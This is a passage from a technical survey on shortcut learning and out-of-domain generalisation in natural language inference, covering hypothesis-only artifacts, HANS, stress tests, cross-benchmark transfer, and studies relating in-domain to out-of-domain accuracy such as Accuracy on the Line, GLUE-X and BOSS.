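The value is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. In MultiNLI, "never", "no" and "nothing" are associated with contradiction, "some", "various" and "sometimes" with entailment, and "because" and "popular" with neutral. Liu and colleagues also extracted phrases, which are even stronger clues to the label. In the training data, 90% of the hypotheses containing "are never" are contradictions, and 78% of those containing "because he was" are neutral.

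The assignment probably encouraged these habits. A worker's quickest way to write something definitely false is to negate the premise, and a safe way to write something definitely true is to make the premise vaguer. For a sentence that might be true, the worker can add a reason or detail that the premise doesn't mention. These methods don't depend on the subject, so the resulting clues predict the label as well for a fundraising letter as for a travel guide. Some of the strongest clues in SNLI, which uses image captions, do depend on the subject, such as "outdoors" for entailment and "sleeping" for contradiction, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photograph.

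### Easy and hard examples

To test whether better systems rely on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. They scored three systems that compare the two sentences word by word. Each cell gives accuracy on seen genres before the slash and on unseen genres after it.

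| System | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0 / 72.1 | 85.3 / 85.7 | 55.8 / 56.2 |
| ESIM | 74.1 / 73.1 | 86.2 / 85.2 | 59.3 / 58.9 |
| DIIN | 77.0 / 76.5 | 87.6 / 86.8 | 64.1 / 64.4 |

All three systems were 22 to 30 points less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. The clues also explain about 0.4 of the one point that ESIM lost on the unseen genres, because the unseen half has fewer easy pairs than the seen half (52.3% against 53.9%) and ESIM is about 27 points less accurate on hard pairs.

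On the hard pairs, where clues in the hypotheses don't help, the same table shows a difference of at most 0.4 points between seen and unseen genres, with a margin of error of about two points. DAM and DIIN did slightly better on the unseen genres. This is the best argument against the rival explanation, because if shared clues were the only reason for equal scores, the hard pairs should show a gap between seen and unseen genres.

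That could be genuine inference, but it could also come from artifacts, which Gururangan and colleagues point out remain in the hard pairs. For example, if "no" usually signals a contradiction, removing the contradictions that contain it leaves "no" mostly in entailed or neutral pairs, which creates a new clue. The split also can't remove clues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap, because fastText was given only one of them. In SNLI, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise for 8.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.2% of the others, and the trend is similar in MultiNLI.

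The low scores on hard pairs are also an imperfect measure of ability. The researchers selected these pairs because the clues had misled a classifier, so the clues should mislead any system that gives them some weight. ESIM would probably score above 59% on data without clues. And some clues reflect real knowledge of language. A worker who turns "dog" into "animal" produces a true entailment, and a model has to know that dogs are animals to recognise it. The individual examples are correct, but certain kinds of example carry a particular label too often.

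Later models depend less on the clues. Liu and colleagues built their own easy and hard sets using phrases that occur with one label at least 70% of the time. In a hard pair, every such phrase in the hypothesis is associated with a wrong label. All the scores below are from unseen genres.

| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.4 | 92.7 | 54.4 | 38.3 |
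| ESIM | 76.7 | 93.9 | 65.6 | 28.3 |
| BERT Base | 83.4 | 95.2 | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| XLNet Base | 86.5 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.2 | 96.5 | 81.4 | 15.1 |

The difference in accuracy between easy and hard pairs is less than half as large for RoBERTa as for InferSent, a simple BiLSTM encoder. If accuracy were even across genres because models relied on phrases in the hypotheses, a gap between genres should have appeared as they relied on those phrases less. Yet on the GLUE leaderboard, the gaps between genres for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were about as small as those for the 2017 encoders. This evidence isn't decisive, since pretraining may have made up for the loss, but it suggests that the phrases explain at most part of the stronger models' even accuracy.

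There is more direct evidence for one of the RepEval entries, Nie and Bansal's encoder. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) took models trained on complete MultiNLI pairs and deleted the premises at test time. Nie and Bansal's encoder still scored 45.2% on seen genres and 45.4% on unseen ones, about ten points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa scored between 35% and 36%.

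Aspillaga and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer models relate the two sentences to each other. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that was never trained on empty premises may respond to them arbitrarily and still rely on the wording of the hypothesis when a premise is present. The remaining difference between easy and hard pairs suggests that RoBERTa does rely on that wording.

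### Stress tests of the RepEval systems

Another way to expose a shortcut is to change the examples so that the shortcut fails but the right answer stays the same. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began with the mistakes of Nie and Bansal's encoder. In a sample from the seen genres, they attributed 29% of its errors to word overlap. The encoder tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words and neutral when they shared few. Another 13% of the errors involved negation words that led it to predict contradiction. They found no obvious cause for 26%.

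They then built large test sets around these weaknesses, mostly by altering the MultiNLI development pairs:

- In the word-overlap test, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis. A statement that is always true cannot change the label, but it makes the hypothesis less similar to the premise.
- In the negation test, they added "and false is not true", which also brings in the word "not".
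- In the antonym test, they replaced one word of a sentence with its opposite and paired the result with the original, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The right answer is contradiction.

Sentences that end in "and true is true" are odd, so the researchers had three annotators label a sample from the word-overlap test. Their answers matched the official label 91% of the time, no worse than agreement on the original corpus. For the antonym test, at least two of three annotators accepted contradiction as the label for 86% of the sampled pairs.

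The six encoders tested included three RepEval entries and the organisers' baseline. Aspillaga and colleagues later ran the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the same data. Each cell again gives accuracy on seen genres, then on unseen genres.

| System | Original pairs | Word overlap | Negation | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 / 74.8 | 47.2 / 47.1 | 39.5 / 40.0 | 15.1 / 19.3 |
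| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 / 72.8 | 58.3 / 58.4 | 52.4 / 52.2 | 11.6 / 9.3 |
| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3 / 71.6 | 53.7 / 54.4 | 49.5 / 50.4 | 36.4 / 32.8 |
| InferSent | 70.3 / 70.6 | 50.0 / 50.2 | 46.8 / 46.6 | 14.4 / 10.2 |
| Organisers' BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 / 70.8 | 57.0 / 58.5 | 51.4 / 51.9 | 13.2 / 9.8 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 / 64.2 | 53.6 / 55.6 | 43.7 / 44.2 | 6.3 / 3.6 |
| BERT Large | 86.0 / 86.1 | 61.2 / 56.8 | 57.3 / 57.6 | 64.6 / 59.2 |
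| XLNet Large | 89.2 / 89.1 | 71.0 / 68.9 | 60.0 / 59.5 | 74.7 / 70.9 |
| RoBERTa Large | 90.0 / 89.7 | 64.3 / 62.3 | 59.0 / 58.5 | 63.9 / 59.2 |

The word-overlap test adds four irrelevant words, which lowered the accuracy of Nie and Bansal's encoder by 27 points. On the original pairs, the encoder had been more than ten points better than the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, but on this test it was at least six points worse. Across the six encoders, the correlation between accuracy on the original pairs and on the word-overlap test is −0.1, so MultiNLI accuracy did not predict which systems could ignore the extra phrase.

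Yet for all six encoders, the gap between scores on seen and unseen genres stayed almost as small as before, at most two points on the word-overlap and negation tests. By this measure, an encoder that scores 47% on both seen and unseen genres is as "domain-independent" as one that scores 74% on both.

The errors on the antonym test suggest that word overlap caused them. The two sentences in each pair match except for one word, such as "love" in one and "hate" in the other. Five of the six encoders did much worse than chance, and 86 to 88% of all errors were pairs wrongly labeled as entailment. The encoders did better when the particular opposites had appeared in the training data. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst system got right, 90% occur in a contradiction in the training data, compared with 57% of those that both got wrong.

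The case is less clear on the other two tests. When Naik and colleagues added "and true is true", the share of errors in which Chen and colleagues' system wrongly chose neutral rose from 33% to 85%, as one would expect if the system treats low overlap as a sign of neutrality. For Nie and Bansal's encoder the share rose only from 33% to 43%, so something else must have caused much of its large drop in accuracy. The encoder was also sensitive to noise in general. A single misspelled word in the hypothesis lowered its accuracy to about 50%, while Chen and colleagues' system lost four or five points.

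The negation test also did not work as intended. Most of the additional errors were wrong predictions of neutral, whereas encoders that simply associated "not" with contradiction should have wrongly predicted contradiction more often. The added phrase seems to have lowered accuracy by making the sentences less alike.

Training the BiLSTM baseline on a distracting phrase taught it to ignore only that phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained it on a mixture of ordinary pairs and pairs ending in "and false is not true". It then scored about 69% on pairs with that ending, but only 49% when they switched the ending to "green is not red".

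The three pretrained models were much better with antonyms, but lost 18 to 29 points when the irrelevant phrase was added to the hypothesis. On the word-overlap test, they also did worse on the unseen genres than on the familiar ones, a difference that didn't appear in their ordinary accuracy. BERT scored 4.4 points lower on the unseen genres, and XLNet and RoBERTa about two points lower, with a margin of error of 1.4 points or less. Harder premises can't easily explain this, since the older encoders did equally well or better on the unseen half of the same test. BERT's equal scores on familiar and unseen genres in the original pairs were therefore less robust than they seemed.

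It is not obvious why the phrase lowers these models' accuracy. BERT's errors were mostly entailments that it labelled neutral, while RoBERTa mostly labelled neutral pairs as entailments. When Aspillaga and colleagues repeated the phrase up to five times in the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy returned almost to its original level, which is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation based on word overlap.

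### Transfer to SNLI and SICK

Altered sentences are artificial, and a model might still handle ordinary text from a different dataset well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* by training six models on one NLI dataset and scoring them on another. They used MultiNLI, SNLI and SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs whose sentences were generated automatically from captions of photographs and videos.

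MultiNLI and SNLI contain different text, but for both datasets, workers invented hypotheses to fit a given label. SICK's text is similar to SNLI's, but its sentences were not collected this way.

| Model | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SICK | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM encoder | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
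| ESIM | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| BERT Base | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

BERT beat the simple encoder by 11 points on MultiNLI, but by less than one point on SICK. ESIM beat the simple encoder by almost four points on MultiNLI, but was six points worse on SICK. In these comparisons, MultiNLI accuracy barely predicted which model would do better on SICK.

BERT trained on SNLI lost 15 points on MultiNLI, where the text is different but the hypotheses were written in a similar way, and more than 33 on SICK, where the text is similar but the examples were produced differently. The rival explanation predicts this pattern, because a model that had learned the habits of crowd writers would keep that advantage on MultiNLI and lose it on SICK. The simple encoder lost about 30 points on both, so the change of text hurt it about as much as the change of method.

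However, the paper's error examples suggest that SICK also defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI, closer to strict logic. In one pair, a young child runs over fallen leaves in one sentence and lies on a leaf-covered gravel road in the other. SICK's label is neutral, presumably because, as with the two boats, there could be two children. BERT chose contradiction, which is right under the convention most SNLI writers followed. The same thing happened with a cowboy and a cowgirl riding around a barrel.

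SICK's labels are also inconsistent in places. If one sentence contradicts another, the second should also contradict the first, but *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites earlier work showing that annotators sometimes marked a contradiction in only one direction.

The objection explains some of BERT's errors on SICK, but not all. BERT trained on MultiNLI labelled a pair of sentences neutral when one described a "tan dog" and the other a "dog with a tan coat" doing the same thing, although each sentence implies the other. It also chose entailment for a pair about a blond child and a child with dark hair on the same slide. Both answers are wrong under any labelling convention. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis printed only a few examples and did not count the types of error, so their results don't show how much of the 29-point drop comes from differences in labelling and how much from failures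 of understanding.

The comparison between MultiNLI and SNLI avoids most of this difficulty. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI, but this drop understates the transfer loss because SNLI is easier. BERT trained on SNLI scored 90.4% on SNLI, 10 points higher than BERT trained on MultiNLI. The equivalent loss when transferring from SNLI to MultiNLI was 8.5 points. Between single genres of MultiNLI, BERT's average transfer loss was only 2.6 points.

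If we treat SNLI as an eleventh genre, moving to it lowers BERT's accuracy three to four times as much as an ordinary change of genre within MultiNLI. The unfamiliar captions may fully explain the larger drop, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that SNLI and MultiNLI may also contain different artifacts.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The HANS test set (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models rely on word overlap. It contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs built from templates. The hypothesis always reuses words from the premise, but in half the pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

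McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and scored every copy on HANS. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On the seen genres of the MultiNLI development set, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs on average.

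HANS covers three rules of thumb that work well on MultiNLI but are wrong in general. For each rule, the table gives an example where it fails, along with the mean accuracy of the 100 copies on cases where the rule gives the right answer and on cases where it gives the wrong one.

| Rule | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | Rule right | Rule wrong (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the premise's words is entailed | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 96 | 28 (5–55) |
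| Any unbroken string of words from the premise is entailed | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 5 (1–14) |
| Any complete grammatical part of the premise is entailed | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 99 | 13 (3–24) |

The copies chose entailment for nearly all the pairs, whether or not it was right, but their accuracy varied widely on pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. The clearest case is a swap of subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", and recognizing this takes only basic grammar. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. When the premise also contained a phrase such as "behind the manager", the range was 4% to 76%.

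Chance in the choice of test questions can't explain such a spread, because every copy answered the same questions and each of the 30 kinds of pair has about 1,000 examples. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of training examples determine which one a copy reaches. MultiNLI contains few sentences on which the wrong solutions would fail.

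This is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a model by its benchmark score than if all the copies had failed equally. The two copies at the extremes have the same design, the same training data and almost the same benchmark accuracy, so no formula based on that accuracy could predict the difference between them.

The copies do differ internally, but only in their later layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the ten copies that scored best on the word-overlap pairs with the ten that scored worst. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured the combination's accuracy on MultiNLI. Joining two copies from the same group hardly reduced accuracy, wherever the join was. Joining a good copy to a bad one reduced it markedly if the join came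 after about three quarters of the layers. All the copies seem to compute similar features of the sentences early on but use them differently later.

This fits an objection to the usual reading of HANS. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) argue that a model can score low on such a test even if it has the relevant knowledge, often because the final classifier draws the line between labels in the wrong place for the new data. If so, BERT has learned more about grammar than its HANS score suggests. The score still shows how often the fine-tuned model is wrong, which is what matters when using a benchmark to predict accuracy.

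Experiments that discourage the shortcut also suggest that BERT can learn better. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts in a dataset and trains a model not to depend on them. Ordinary BERT Base scored 84.6% on the seen genres of MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs for which the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Training with this method raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, averaged over three runs that varied widely. MultiNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so that benchmark alone would not have shown the improvement.

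### Newer models

Larger models do much better on HANS, though developers of large language models seldom report such results. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper included an NLI benchmark. The most recent published scores therefore come from models well behind today's best. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, compared GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples, with BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tests a small recent model with a few examples in the prompt.

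| Model | MultiNLI, seen genres | HANS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, mean of ten runs | 84 | 52 | Min and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | – | 52 | *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 89 | 75 | Two earlier studies cited by Min and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 82 | Min and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with a diagram of each sentence's meaning | 75 | 87 | Min and colleagues |

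GPT-4o scored seven points higher than BERT on MultiNLI and 30 points higher on HANS, so MultiNLI greatly understated the difference between them. The small Gemma model scored barely above chance on HANS, so recent models can evidently fail this test too.

A higher HANS score can come from a new bias that cancels an old one, as the last row shows. When Min and colleagues added a formal description of who did what to whom in each sentence, GPT-4o's score rose by five points on HANS but fell by 16 on MultiNLI. They found that the descriptions exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model less likely to choose entailment. This helps on HANS because models usually choose entailment too often there.

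Fine-tuning can also undo some of the gains in robustness. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues report in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* that when large language models gained accuracy from fine-tuning on an NLI dataset, they lost a great deal on other datasets. After very little fine-tuning, accuracy also depends heavily on the test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 32 SNLI examples scored 72% on a two-label version of MultiNLI and 57% on HANS.

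Makers of new NLI datasets now often check for clues in the hypotheses, but not always in a way that would find them. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports that the F1 score of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fell from 87 to 24 when the model received only the hypotheses. The paper concludes that the data is robust against simple artifacts, but the model had not been trained on hypotheses from this dataset, so it had no chance to learn the writers' habits. Without a premise, a sensible model should answer neutral. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, four language models did so for essentially every hypothesis when the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated mathematical fact. The experiment by Gururangan and colleagues is stricter because they first trained their classifier on the hypotheses.

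Hypotheses can still contain clues to the label when language models write them instead of crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes NLI datasets built this way. A BERT model trained on SNLI, and given only the hypotheses in both training and testing, labelled 72% of SNLI's own test pairs correctly. Out of domain, on pairs whose hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, it labelled 88% correctly.

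Question answering has a similar problem. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that some of the out-of-domain datasets researchers commonly use to detect reliance on shortcuts do so less well than a simple in-domain evaluation. The paper attributes this partly to shortcuts that the training and test datasets share.

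## Correlations across many models

Studies that compare tens or hundreds of models mostly find that models with better in-domain scores also have better out-of-domain scores. The in-domain scores of the MRQA systems, for example, predicted their out-of-domain scores almost perfectly. Many of the exceptions come from NLI and from test sets that researchers designed to be difficult. One hundred copies of BERT had almost the same MultiNLI accuracy but scored very differently on HANS.

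### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's in-domain accuracy against its accuracy on data from another source. For many pairs of test sets, the points fell close to a straight line. All the data were images, such as photographs of objects, satellite pictures and wildlife camera images.

The line is much straighter after a change of scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so a percentage point means more near the top. The probit transform allows for this. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), the value of z for which Φ(z) = p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the relation is

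Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + b

where D is the training distribution, D′ is the new one, and a and b are the slope and offset of the fitted line.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A replication of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another photo collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | A replication of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
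| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The CIFAR-10 models ranged from decades-old statistical methods to modern neural networks. Stopping training early, changing a network's size or using as little as 1% of the training data only moved a model along the line.

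### A Gaussian model of the line

The distance bounds of classical theory allow almost any out-of-domain accuracy, so they can't explain such regularity. Miller and colleagues offer a deliberately simple model that can. It has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution centred on μ for one label and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the new distribution, the centre and the standard deviation become

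μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

where Δ is a direction chosen at random. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the sign of θᵀx. Multiplied by the true label, θᵀx has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the classifier is right when this product is positive. So

Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/γσ) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

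The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last factor, θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. With many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this cosine is close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier deviates from the line by no more than (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

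In one of the paper's simulations, α is 0.7, β is 0.5, γ is 1 and d is 100,000. If σ is 1, the deviation is below 0.005 on the probit scale with 95% probability. A classifier that is 90% accurate on the original data will then be about 81.5% accurate on the new data, and one that is 99% accurate will be about 94.8% accurate, regardless of how they were trained.

The argument relies on Δ being unrelated to the weights. For text, the equivalent assumption is that a new genre differs from the old ones in ways unrelated to the features the models use. Unfamiliar vocabulary might meet this condition, but a test set like HANS does not, because its makers chose examples on which a known shortcut fails.

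### Where the line fails

Exceptions to the line are possible under the same model. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses Δ, accuracy on the new data can bear almost any relation to accuracy on the old. A classifier can lie above the line if its pretraining data contains information about Δ. The linear relationship also fails if the noise grows more in some directions than in others relative to the original data.

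Miller and colleagues tested the prediction about noise on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 when they added equal noise in every direction and 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

The worst natural exception was a medical task, finding tumour tissue in slides from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The spread remained large after the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

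Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as models trained only on CIFAR-10. When the researchers applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the models followed a different line and lost less accuracy on the replicated test set. Part of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on the original dataset.

### GLUE-X: eight tasks

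The broadest comparison for text is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*. They fine-tuned models on eight tasks from GLUE and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. The study covers 21 models, two of which are large language models that worked from examples in the prompt. The published scores of the other 19 give a correlation of 0.96 between the average on GLUE and the average on the new datasets. The best-fitting line is

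GLUE-X score ≈ 1.20 × GLUE score − 33.2

The correlation varied by task. It was 0.98 for models trained on MultiNLI, but this is less impressive than it looks because one of the three tests in the out-of-domain average is very similar to the in-domain test. It is the mismatched half of MultiNLI, and models score nearly the same on it as on the matched half. The other two tests, SNLI and SICK, must account for nearly all of the average drop of 12 points.

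The weakest of these relations was for MRPC, a small dataset in which a model decides whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues describe the relation as inverse, but their own scores give a positive correlation of 0.60. MRPC scores could still be very misleading about individual models. ELECTRA-base beat T5-small by two points on MRPC (91.1 to 89.1) but lost to it by 12 on paraphrases from other sources (59.5 to 71.6).

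### Effective robustness

When a line fits well, a model's distance from it is more informative than its gap. Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-domain score lies above what its in-domain score predicts:

effective robustness(f) = acc_D′(f) − B(acc_D(f))

Here B is a baseline curve fitted to ordinary models, usually Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(p) + b). GLUE averages combine accuracy with other metrics, so this example uses the line above instead. T5-small scored 80.35 on GLUE, from which the line predicts a GLUE-X score of 62.8. Its actual score was 65.4, so its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

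The strongest model, ELECTRA-large, has almost the same gap as T5-small, 14.6 points against 14.9. But the line predicts a smaller gap for a stronger model, so ELECTRA-large's effective robustness is only 1.2 points. Effective robustness separates models that do better on new text because they are better in general from models that lose less accuracy than the line predicts. It does not measure whether the baseline is good enough to use. A model exactly on the GLUE-X line has an effective robustness of zero and still loses about 16 to 17 points.

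### Over 350 question-answering models

Awadalla and colleagues compared their models' SQuAD scores with their average scores on the 15 other datasets, and used the trend for fully fine-tuned models as the baseline for effective robustness. That trend is roughly linear on a logit scale, which is similar to a probit scale, and they conclude that in many cases in-domain performance alone determines out-of-domain performance. The near-perfect fits in the SQuAD replication, which used four of the same datasets, are consistent with this conclusion.

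How a model was adapted to SQuAD mattered more than the model's architecture. Two common ways to fine-tune a language model for question answering are to add a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, and to train the model to write the answer as text. With only a few training examples, models with the added layer stayed near the baseline, while models that wrote the answer were above it. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that writing the answer preserves some of the robustness a model had before fine-tuning because it uses the existing weights.

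Updating fewer weights did not have this benefit. Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA train only a small set of weights and freeze the rest. None was noticeably more or less robust than ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind, although freezing weights might be expected to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining.

Fitting a single line to all question-answering models would therefore be misleading. SQuAD scores predict average out-of-domain scores well among fully fine-tuned models, and also among models that learn from examples in the prompt. Comparing models across the two groups requires out-of-domain scores.

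### BOSS: lines, bends and a V

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for harder shifts than those in GLUE-X and the question-answering study, which mostly used existing datasets as they were. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three out-of-domain test sets. They favoured test sets that differed from the training data in source and meaning and that caused a large fall in score.

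They then varied a model's in-domain score by changing its size, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable weights. This produced several patterns across the 15 pairs of datasets:

| Task | Usual relation between in-domain and out-of-domain scores |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Straight line, rising |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | Straight line, rising |
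| Detecting toxic comments | Straight line, rising, with one exception |
| Question answering | Rising slowly, then steeply |
| Natural language inference | Falling, then rising |

Where the relation was linear, its slope was less than one, so the gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy elsewhere grew as models improved. For question answering, the relation was curved. Early progress on SQuAD brought little improvement elsewhere, and later progress brought much more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn dataset-specific cues first and more general knowledge of the task later.

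NLI had the least straightforward pattern. As models improved on MultiNLI from a low level, they got worse on ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models. Past a certain MultiNLI accuracy, both scores rose together. The proposed explanation is that mediocre models learn to rely on cues such as word overlap, which helps on MultiNLI but hurts on ANLI, while better models learn to ignore those cues.

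The falling part of the V is somewhat uncertain because ANLI accuracy stayed between roughly 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The rise is better supported. T5-large scored 89.4% on MultiNLI and 36.2% on ANLI. A T5 model with three billion parameters scored only 1.2 points higher on MultiNLI but almost ten points higher on ANLI, at 46.0%.

The exception in toxicity detection is a rare case of a consistently negative correlation. The researchers tested models trained on reader comments on similar comments to which they had added typos and distracting sentences. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary comments tended to be less accurate on the altered ones. As in the Gaussian model, a shift that targets the models' weaknesses can reverse their usual ranking.

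### Whether robustness on one test predicts robustness on another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni and colleagues, December 2025) tested on NLI whether a model above the line on one new dataset is also above it on others, and found no consistent pattern. A consistent pattern could have let users judge a model's general robustness from a single out-of-domain test.

They used four OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three OLMo2 models, with 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each on examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI, usually 128 of them, and ran each experiment three times. The model had to answer yes if a premise entailed a hypothesis and no otherwise. They removed all neutral pairs because their treatment varies between datasets. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

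During fine-tuning, they saved the model at several points, called checkpoints, and scored each on the training dataset's own test set and on seven others. Scores on two new test sets will usually rise together simply because the model is learning the task. To remove this common cause, they fitted a curve f^d for each new dataset d that predicts its score from the in-domain score. The residual at checkpoint t is

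e_t^d = s_t^(ood:d) − f^d(s_t^ind)

where s_t^ind is the in-domain score and s_t^(ood:d) is the score on dataset d. The partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation of their residuals:

ρ^(d₁,d₂) = corr(e^(d₁), e^(d₂))

The residual resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from the model's own training rather than from other models. A positive partial correlation means that checkpoints which do unexpectedly well on one dataset also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other.

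For the same pair of test sets, the partial correlation could be strongly positive in one model and negative in another. The sign could also differ between pairs within a single model. Larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations, and training on SNLI rather than MultiNLI made no systematic difference.

The final scores also varied widely between datasets. The table gives accuracy for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

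| Test set | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | Several genres | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General entailment pairs | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Templates that defeat word-overlap rules | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
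| PAWS | Similar sentences with words rearranged | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT scored 86.0% on the unseen MultiNLI dataset and no better than chance on PAWS. OLMo2 scored two points lower on MultiNLI, 20 points higher on PAWS, and 16 points lower on the science questions. A user could not have determined which model to prefer from either the in-domain score or the MultiNLI score.

These results don't refute accuracy on the line, because Boglioni and colleagues deliberately removed the effect of in-domain accuracy and compared checkpoints of one model, while earlier studies compared many models. Some of the variation in the correlations' signs may also be noise. OPT scored near 50% on PAWS regardless of its size or training data, and when a model is guessing, there is no reason to expect small changes in its score to correlate with its scores on other tests. But OLMo2 scored well above chance on most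 of these tests, and its correlations were no more consistent. A result on one new test set is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

### Using new datasets to detect shortcuts

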